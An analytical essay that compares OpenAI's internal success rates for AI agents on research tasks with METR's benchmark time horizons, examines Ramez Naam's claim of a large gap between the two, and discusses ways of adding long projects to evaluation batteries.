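OpenAI described its method on 6 September in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) and published new figures in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). In September it used an AI agent to classify sessions from its research organisation, which includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects. It grouped assignments by the estimated time a human would take and calculated success rates only for those whose outcome it could establish. Its chart of monthly progress omitted any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

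Leaving out uncertain outcomes can change the success rate considerably. Suppose 28 of 100 sessions succeed, 52 fail and 20 are unclear. The published rate would be 28 out of 80, or 35%, but the true rate could be from 28% to 48%. It is probably easier to tell whether an agent fixed a crash than whether it suggested a good experiment, so leaving out unclear sessions may also remove much of the open-ended work.

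How human help is counted matters even more. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The November rates include only tasks that agents completed on their own, which made up 35% of tasks of that length in October. If more than half of successes still involved help, the total success rate, including tasks completed with help, would be over 70%. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different periods and reports. An intervention also doesn't prove that the agent would have failed without it, since a researcher may step in to save time, which nobody can do in METR's tests.

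Some errors would instead make agents look better than they are. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that seemingly complete work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. A classifier that missed those mistakes would count the work as a success. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary, and its usage data cover most but not all of its researchers' use of agents.

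### What agents completed alone

The table compares OpenAI's rates with those predicted from METR's results for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The predictions use the logistic curve fitted earlier, which has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, evaluated at the geometric midpoint of each range (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| Estimated human time | OpenAI, March | OpenAI, October | Predicted from METR's tests |
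|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 81% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 71% |

The comparison is inexact because OpenAI's researchers use OpenAI's models and Mythos Preview is Anthropic's. But the October rates are about 35 percentage points below the predictions, even though METR evaluated Mythos Preview months earlier.

The kind of work affected success more than its length did. The next table combines OpenAI's rates for monitoring, launching and serving with TechRadar's rates for three broader categories between August and October. The rates for technical questions and training environments come from a Russian article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

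| Work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs (the long computations in which a model learns) | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users | 25% |

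Success is 11 points lower on four-to-eight-hour tasks than on two-to-four-hour ones, but 54 points lower on serving code than on monitoring. Task length could still explain some of the 54-point gap, because the monitoring and serving-code tasks weren't equally long.

The overall rate can also rise without any improvement in the models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the increase may reflect changes in what researchers delegate. If 43% of all assignments moved from serving code to monitoring, the overall rate would rise by 23 points, as much as the whole increase on two-to-four-hour tasks. Moving 10% of them would raise it by about five points.

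OpenAI's September data show some movement in that direction. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category of agent use in January, and by August technical help and monitoring had grown noticeably. But OpenAI also found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer work, and harder assignments would hide some of the models' improvement. A test battery avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks.

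### Naam's estimate of the gap

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam used company data to argue that tests greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on assignments of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The Google figure comes from a chart that Google DeepMind published with its model Gemini 4 Argon. The chart resembles OpenAI's but covers only one period, so it can't show whether the success rate is rising.

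Naam raised the figure from OpenAI's data to 16 minutes because agents may fail when a request is ambiguous or impossible, or when their tools break. He describes no such adjustment for Google, which may be one reason Google's figure is lower.

For the test side of the comparison, he uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Among models that METR had tested, a rise of about five points went with a doubling of the 80% horizon, so the index can be used to estimate the horizon of a model that METR hasn't tested. The estimate is almost nine hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times its real-work figure, and about six hours for Google, which is 41 times its real-work figure.

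Such large multiples arise partly because success falls slowly as tasks get longer. A logistic curve through OpenAI's two October rates gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The match with Naam's figure is partly luck, because his includes an upward adjustment and OpenAI's data also cover other task lengths. The 80% estimate is weak because both rates are for tasks of at least two hours. Rounding in the published percentages alone could put it anywhere from about 12 to 21 minutes, but hardly changes the 50% horizon.

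Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because the 80% horizon in OpenAI's data grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. For forecasters, whether the gap is widening matters more than its size. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if horizons double every four months, real work would lag the tests by about 20 months, but if the gap keeps widening, the lag would grow.

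OpenAI's rates for March and October support him only at the 80% standard. Curves fitted to those rates give a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months, which is not much slower than METR's trend since 2023. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, although rounding makes that increase very uncertain. The two horizons may have grown at different rates because a steady share of failures, such as those from broken tools, is unrelated to task length. Better models would then keep improving on long tasks while their success rate on short ones stayed below a ceiling.

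### Outsiders' hours and insiders' minutes

METR times skilled people who are new to the code, but an AI company's estimates may assume somebody who works on it every day. In Kwa and colleagues' small experiment with METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. The contractors are therefore the fairer comparison for an agent without prior knowledge of the code.

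If OpenAI's 16 minutes is an insider's time, an outsider would need between 1 hour 20 minutes and 4 hours 48 minutes for the same work, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to between 1.8 and 6.6. Google's nine minutes would become 45 minutes to 2 hours 42 minutes, and its 41-fold gap would shrink to between 2.3 and 8.2. Naam acknowledges this problem and cites an estimate that experts in a field can be up to ten times faster. He argues that gaps of 33 and 41 are still too large to explain this way, and a tenfold correction would still leave gaps of 3.3 and 4.1.

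The same correction would explain most of the difference in success rates on longer tasks. If outsiders need five times as long as insiders, a task that takes an insider two to four hours would take an outsider 10 to 20. METR's curve for Mythos Preview then predicts success rates of 53% for these tasks and 38% for the longer range, compared with OpenAI's October rates of 46% and 35%.

But the multiple may shrink as tasks get longer. Outsiders spend much of their extra time learning how the code works, and some of that happens only once. If an outsider spent 90 minutes learning the code and then worked as fast as an insider, a five-minute job would take 19 times as long, a 16-minute job 6.6 times and a four-hour job only 1.4 times. Naam's gap for OpenAI would then shrink to five, but METR's curve would still predict success rates of 75% and 66% for the two longer ranges, far above OpenAI's.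 Kwa and colleagues found a hint of this pattern in SWE-bench Verified, whose difficulty labels are meant to reflect maintainers' time. For models from the same year, horizons doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 on METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the labels may understate contractors' times most on the easier issues.

That effect makes progress look faster when jobs are measured by how long they take insiders, because an agent passes quickly through many jobs that are short for insiders but not for outsiders. If OpenAI's estimates are insiders' times, that can help explain why its 80% horizon is short, but not why the horizon grew slowly.

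OpenAI describes its human times as the time "a human" would take, which could mean a member of the team or any competent programmer. If the classifier estimated times for a newcomer, the tests and OpenAI's data already use similar human times, and this explanation fails. OpenAI could settle this by timing team members and newcomers on a sample of logged assignments.

### Vague requests and chosen work

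If a fifth of all requests were impossible, an agent could reach 80% success only by completing all the others, which no real agent would do. If one in ten of OpenAI's October requests was impossible, removing those and refitting the curve would raise the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 26. If one in five was impossible, the horizon would rise to about 44 minutes, or 2.7 times the original figure.

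Naam has already allowed for such requests at OpenAI, so this can narrow his gap there only if he allowed too little for them. A correction of this size would reduce the gap at Google from 41 to between 15 and 25.

Leaving out impossible requests is reasonable, but leaving out all ambiguous ones is less so. A good employee given a vague instruction asks what it means or works it out from the team's earlier decisions, so an agent that guesses wrongly has failed at part of the job. Leaving such sessions out makes the log more like a test with a precise brief, which hides one of the differences the comparison should reveal.

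Wrong estimates of how long tasks take could also shorten the 80% horizon. If a quarter of the assignments labelled 15 minutes really take a day, an agent that fails those and completes all the others would score 75%. METR's estimates for its test tasks were often wrong by a factor of two or more, and estimates based on chat requests may be worse, because a request usually contains less information than a finished test task.

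Researchers' choices about what to delegate could raise or lower the success rate. If they hand over only what they expect an agent to manage, the rate would be higher than for the rest of their work, and the true gap would be wider. They may also try agents on anything, because a failed attempt takes little effort, and that would lower the rate. Nobody can measure either effect without a sample of the work researchers kept for themselves.

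### The part that METR didn't measure

The benchmark estimates of nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google are extrapolations. METR put the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes, though Naam gives it as four hours. From METR's figure, the horizon would have to double about one and a half times to reach nine hours and about once to reach six. Both estimates assume that later gains on the capabilities index raised the horizon at the same rate as earlier ones.

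If METR's figure for Mythos Preview is right, extrapolation can therefore account for a factor of at most 2.8 in OpenAI's gap and 2 in Google's. It affects other estimates more. In a chart that Naam reproduces, Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate that the best models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Tasks of that length are at least as long as the longest task in TH1.1.

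The next table applies the two corrections in turn. It assumes that both companies estimated insiders' times and that the multiple of 5 to 18 holds at these lengths.

| Benchmark-based horizon divided by real-work horizon | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Naam's comparison | 33 | 41 |
| With insiders' times converted to outsiders' | 1.8 to 6.6 | 2.3 to 8.2 |
| With METR's measured figure for Mythos Preview as well | 0.6 to 2.3 | 1.1 to 4.1 |

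A value below 1 would mean that agents do better at work than on tests. The last row is too favourable to the tests, because the strongest models of October were probably better than Mythos Preview. The middle row is a better guide, and in it agents' horizons are roughly two to eight times shorter at work than on tests. Differences between tidy tasks and real ones could plausibly explain this. If the companies didn't use insiders' times, most of Naam's gap remains.

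Naam is right that a nine-hour horizon on METR's scale doesn't mean a researcher can hand over nine hours of her own work. But his multiples don't show that METR measured its tasks badly, because he and METR use different people's working times, which may account for a factor of up to 18 in the difference.

### Why the logs don't cover month-long projects

The longest range in OpenAI's headline figures is four to eight hours. A month-long project would normally appear in a log as many separate sessions, each with its own result. If 60 sessions succeed but the researcher abandons the project because the pieces didn't fit together, the log could still contain 60 successes. An agent might also fail half its sessions on a project that a person eventually rescues. To learn about whole projects, OpenAI would have to link each project's sessions and record the project's outcome.

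The rule about small samples can also exclude long assignments. If only 30 people in a month gave an agent a task lasting several days, OpenAI's September chart would omit the result. Yet OpenAI said in the same report that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system for well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition specifies human direction, so OpenAI's claim can be true even if agents complete only a third of day-long tasks alone. The claim is better evidence of what agents and researchers can do together than of what agents can complete by themselves.

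Researchers value that kind of help. In a poll that Infobae describes, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer and a 2024 model. By October the median researcher was using $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. An agent that fails half its three-hour assignments can still be very useful to somebody who can spot the failures and start several attempts at once.

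The most open-ended parts of the work have mostly stayed with people. In September, very little of what agents wrote at OpenAI was high-level planning. According to Infobae, the researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra credited people with all its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. A log that scores completed assignments would probably record that suggestion as one successful answer to a short question.

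## Ways to give long projects a place in a battery

Company logs mostly cover sessions of a few hours, so a claim of generality that includes month-long work needs other evidence. Evaluators can add complete projects to a battery, or segments that start from a saved midpoint of a project. They can also keep the existing tasks but change the scoring, either by publishing a separate score for each range of task lengths or by requiring a minimum score in the longest range. They can also publish records of real projects alongside the test results.

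| Design | What it measures | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few complete projects | Whether a system can finish connected work | Weeks of skilled time per project | Precision, because the sample is small |
| Segments from a saved midpoint | Whether a system can do one stage, given good earlier work | Preparing and checking each midpoint | Effects of the system's own early decisions, and the choice of what to do next |
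| A separate score for each length band | How success changes with length | Enough tasks in every band | Work longer than the longest band |
| A minimum in the longest band | Whether success on long tasks clears a bar | Enough long tasks, and an argument for the bar | Differences between systems on the same side of the bar |
| Records of real projects | What agents and people finish in ordinary work | Access to private records | A fixed set of tasks that every system attempts |

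### A few complete projects

DeliverBench is the clearest published example. Liu and colleagues could mark an agent down at the end of a project for mishandling a correction the client made halfway through. No other design tests this as directly, but a success rate based on a handful of projects is very imprecise.

Suppose an agent completes three of ten projects. Its observed success rate is 30%, but its true rate on projects of that kind could be much higher or lower. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate a range for a proportion, keeps every true rate p that satisfies

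|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p̂ is the observed rate and n is the number of projects. The square root is the typical distance between the observed and true rates, and about 95% of results fall within 1.96 times that distance. If the true rate were 60%, the typical distance for ten projects would be 15.5 percentage points, so a result of 30% would only just fall within the range.

| Projects | Successes | 95% interval for the true rate |
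|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 11% to 60% |
| 30 | 9 | 17% to 48% |
| 100 | 30 | 22% to 40% |
| 300 | 90 | 25% to 35% |

Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many projects. Running the agent again on the same ten projects helps much less, because repeated runs of a task usually end the same way.

In DeliverBench, the two best systems scored at least 75 on four of the 11 projects, which gives an interval of 15% to 65%. Three systems never reached 75, and their interval is 0% to 26%. Eleven projects can't firmly separate the best systems from the worst on this measure, though the average scores separate them more clearly. The intervals are also too narrow, because the formula assumes that evaluators drew the projects at random from all the work the claim covers. Liu and colleagues instead used projects that their experts could supply, and four of the 11 are in finance.

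Small samples are better for finding large gaps than small ones. If people finish 60% of a kind of project and agents finish 20%, about 20 to 25 projects attempted by each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If agents finish 50%, the same chance would require almost 400 each. A few projects can therefore refute a strong claim of generality much more easily than they can confirm one. An agent that completed ten out of ten could still have a true success rate as low as 72%.

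Measuring high reliability takes the largest samples. In the METR note, Kwa estimates that measuring 99% reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks per length band. A system that fails 1% of the time has a 74% chance of completing 30 tasks without a failure, but only a 5% chance of completing 300. Kwa wants diverse tasks because a narrow set might leave out the kind the system fails. He adds that if 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero.

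Automatic construction makes larger samples practical for some kinds of work. Li and colleagues report that each hand-built task in their terminal benchmark needed a plausible project, a reproducible solution, hidden tests and a grader that gives partial credit. For their reconstruction tasks, they use a working program's outputs as the answers. This works only where a program can supply the right answer, so a battery that grows this way gains verifiable tasks much faster than open-ended ones.

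### Starting from a saved midpoint

Evaluators can get more results from one project by dividing it into segments. In the billing example, they could save a correct copy of the system with the customer records and price lists already moved, then ask an agent only to import the old invoices. If that takes a person eight hours, one timed attempt costs $800 instead of $16,000. But a newcomer would first have to learn what had already been done, so the segment times would add up to more than the time for the whole project.

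*AgentIF-OneDay* has agents start from existing work on a small scale, in about a fifth of its 104 tasks. In one, the agent gets a floor plan and a spreadsheet of constraints, such as which areas must be visible or kept apart, and has to rearrange the plan to satisfy them all.

In *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much starting from a saved midpoint raises an agent's score. They used AI agents, with human review, to group past changes to seven open-source programs into 98 milestones, each a coherent addition to a program. In the independent test, a coding agent starts each milestone from a correct copy of the code. In the continuous test, it builds each milestone on the code it wrote for earlier ones.

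The score for a milestone is the harmonic mean of recall (R) and precision (P), 2PR/(P + R), which stays low if either measure is low. Recall is the share of tests for the new features that the agent makes pass. Precision is the share of changed test results that changed for the better. An agent that adds every feature but breaks as many tests as it fixes has a recall of 1 and a precision of about 0.5, so it scores about 0.67.

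Agents scored over 80% in the independent test, but the best score in the continuous test was 38%, by Claude Opus 4.6. On scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. Both tests used the same milestones, so the difficulty of individual milestones can't explain the fall. Agents kept adding features at a fairly steady rate, but damage to existing features accumulated faster than they repaired it. No agent fully completed more than about 13% of the milestones, and most of those came early.

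The scoring makes the fall look steeper than a plain count of working features would. A milestone has on average 17 tests for new features and 6,218 for existing ones. An agent that passes all 17 new-feature tests but breaks 17 of the existing-feature tests (0.3%) loses about half its precision. If it never repairs the fault, it probably loses points at later milestones too. Penalizing the fault repeatedly is defensible, because users would keep running into it, but a score of 38% doesn't mean the agent did 38% of the work. The models also date from early 2026 or before.

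The gap between the two tests shows why evaluators can't simply multiply segment results. For a project with stages A and B,

P(both succeed) = P(A succeeds) × P(B succeeds, starting from the agent's own A).

A segment test replaces the last term with the chance that B succeeds when it starts from a good version of A. The two probabilities can differ even when the agent's own A passes every test, because working code can still be hard to extend. If an agent completes 80% of weekly segments from saved midpoints, multiplying gives 0.8⁴, or 41%, for a four-week project. This estimate is too high if the agent tends to leave itself a poor starting point, and too low if it can repair earlier mistakes. Deng and colleagues' results suggest that poor starting points were the larger problem for these models.

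A saved midpoint also takes away the agent's choice of what to do next. Someone has already decided that the invoices are worth importing and that they come after the price lists. Even the continuous test in SWE-Milestone doesn't give the agent this choice, because a planner outside the agent releases each milestone once the agent has finished those it depends on. The instructions average 1,348 words, and an AI agent drafted them from the code that human programmers eventually wrote, which nobody has when starting a real project.

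Evaluators could recover part of what is lost by testing a project in segments if they also saved flawed midpoints, including ones that agents produced. Starting an agent from a flawed midpoint would show whether it can find and repair earlier mistakes, without running the whole project. This suggestion goes beyond SWE-Milestone's independent test.

### A separate score for each length band

Once a battery has tasks of several lengths, reporting results separately for each length takes almost no extra work. OpenAI already reports separate rates for two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour assignments.

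Li and colleagues' results show how a total score can hide that the lower-scoring model is better at some tasks, although they divided tasks by kind instead of length. GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol overall, by 0.69 to 0.67. Its lead came from the reconstruction tasks, on which it averaged 0.93 to Sol's 0.84. On the other 47 tasks, Sol was slightly ahead, by 0.57 to 0.54. The total could mislead someone choosing a model to repair a large analysis program.

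Scoring each band separately requires enough tasks in each one. When METR more than doubled its tasks of eight hours or more for TH1.1, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 20.4 hours to 12.2, even though the estimate rose slightly. But a model that solved three of TH1.1's five tasks of 16 hours or more would still have an interval of 23% to 88% for its success rate in that band. The band for month-long projects would be empty, but separate scores would at least make that gap harder to overlook than an average would.

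### A minimum result in the longest band

A battery that reports separate scores still needs a rule for deciding whether a system counts as general. One option is to require a minimum success rate on the longest tasks, however well the system does on the rest. This is a suggestion, and none of the batteries described so far has such a rule. The most similar rule is in DeliverBench, which gives a project a score of zero if it has certain serious faults, whatever else the agent got right.

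In the invented battery of 100 tasks from earlier, the system averaged 86% but solved only half of the eight-hour tasks. It would pass if the rule required only an average of 80%, but fail if the rule also required at least 60% in every length band.

The model's results are the same under both rules. The verdict changes only because the average lets success on short tasks make up for failure on long ones, while the minimum does not. Under the average, a system with the same results on the shorter tasks would still score 81% and pass even if it failed all ten eight-hour tasks.

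As with the choice of weights, the better rule depends on the claim. An average suits a claim about the share of requests a system can handle, but a minimum better suits the claim that a system can do most *kinds* of work, because that claim is about range. Evaluators should also fix the bands before they see any results. If they merged the one-hour and eight-hour tasks into one band, the system would solve 72.5% of the tasks in it and pass again.

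Small samples make a strict minimum unreliable. With ten eight-hour tasks, a system with a true success rate of 60% would fail about 37% of the time by solving five or fewer, and one with a true rate of 50% would pass about 38% of the time by solving six or more. Evaluators could require the lower end of the 95% interval to reach 60%, but a system would then have to solve all ten tasks, because solving nine gives a lower end of 59.6%. With 100 tasks, 70 successes would be enough. But for month-long projects, timing three people on each of 100 tasks would cost $4.8 million at the rate assumed earlier.

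### Records of real projects beside the test

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasters should rely on records of real work now that some exist. These records avoid tests' bias towards work that a program can mark, but the work differs between companies and changes from month to month. The records are therefore better used to check whether a test score carries over to real work than averaged into the score.

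The main obstacle is that companies control the records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Newsroom America, it concluded that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there. METR could share its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. METR described what was missing and said that much of it could plausibly be read in several ways, but outsiders can't check whether they would have read it as METR did. Naam likewise uses little data from Anthropic, because the company has published less detail than OpenAI.

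Interviews can provide information that success rates don't. Infobae reports that some OpenAI researchers thought agents still lacked "research taste" and produced poor work that people had to review closely before building on it.

Companies could make their records much more useful by listing each project when it begins, with its goal and the expected number of human hours. They would later report the outcome of every listed project, including those they abandoned. Medical researchers register trials in advance for a similar reason, because failed trials otherwise tend to go unpublished. This too is a suggestion, since OpenAI's published rates cover assignments, not whole projects.

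### How much help to allow

Requiring a system to finish a months-long project alone may demand more than anyone demands of people. A programmer replacing the billing system would show it to the accountants, ask about strange records and have a colleague test the refunds. People also failed in about half of METR's timed attempts at its longer tasks, though often for reasons unrelated to ability. Morris and colleagues would count a failure against a system only if people can typically do the task, and it isn't obvious that a typical professional could finish a 160-hour project without talking to anybody.

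These are good reasons to change the human comparison, but they don't justify leaving projects out. If a programmer gets an hour of review every Friday and a colleague to test the result, the agent should get the same review and be free to divide the work among several agents. Evaluators can then compare how often each side finishes. Suppose people complete 60% of the projects under those conditions and agents complete 20%. It would make no sense to require agents to complete 95%, but a lack of help would no longer explain why they finish fewer projects than people do.

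Equal help is difficult to measure. Kwa points out that an AI that needs half as many interventions may still need more than half as much human labour, because its remaining failures will probably be more complex and take longer to fix. Evaluators should therefore count the hours people spend, which Kwa thinks would require detailed records such as screen recordings. Without AI, the billing project takes 164 hours of human work, including four hours of review. An agent that finishes it with the same four hours of review has replaced the programmer. If an engineer also has to spend 40 hours correcting the agent's work, the total is 44 hours, which saves almost three-quarters of the labour but is weaker evidence that the agent can do such projects.

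The kind of help matters as well as the amount. A manager who says that refunds look wrong gives the agent much less help than one who names the faulty line of code. DeliverBench's instructions for each subtask and SWE-Milestone's planner both do some of a project leader's work. Giving people the same instructions would make the comparison fair, but the comparison would test only how well people and AI systems carry out somebody else's plan. To find out whether a system can plan a long project, evaluators have to withhold the plan from both the system and the people it is compared with.
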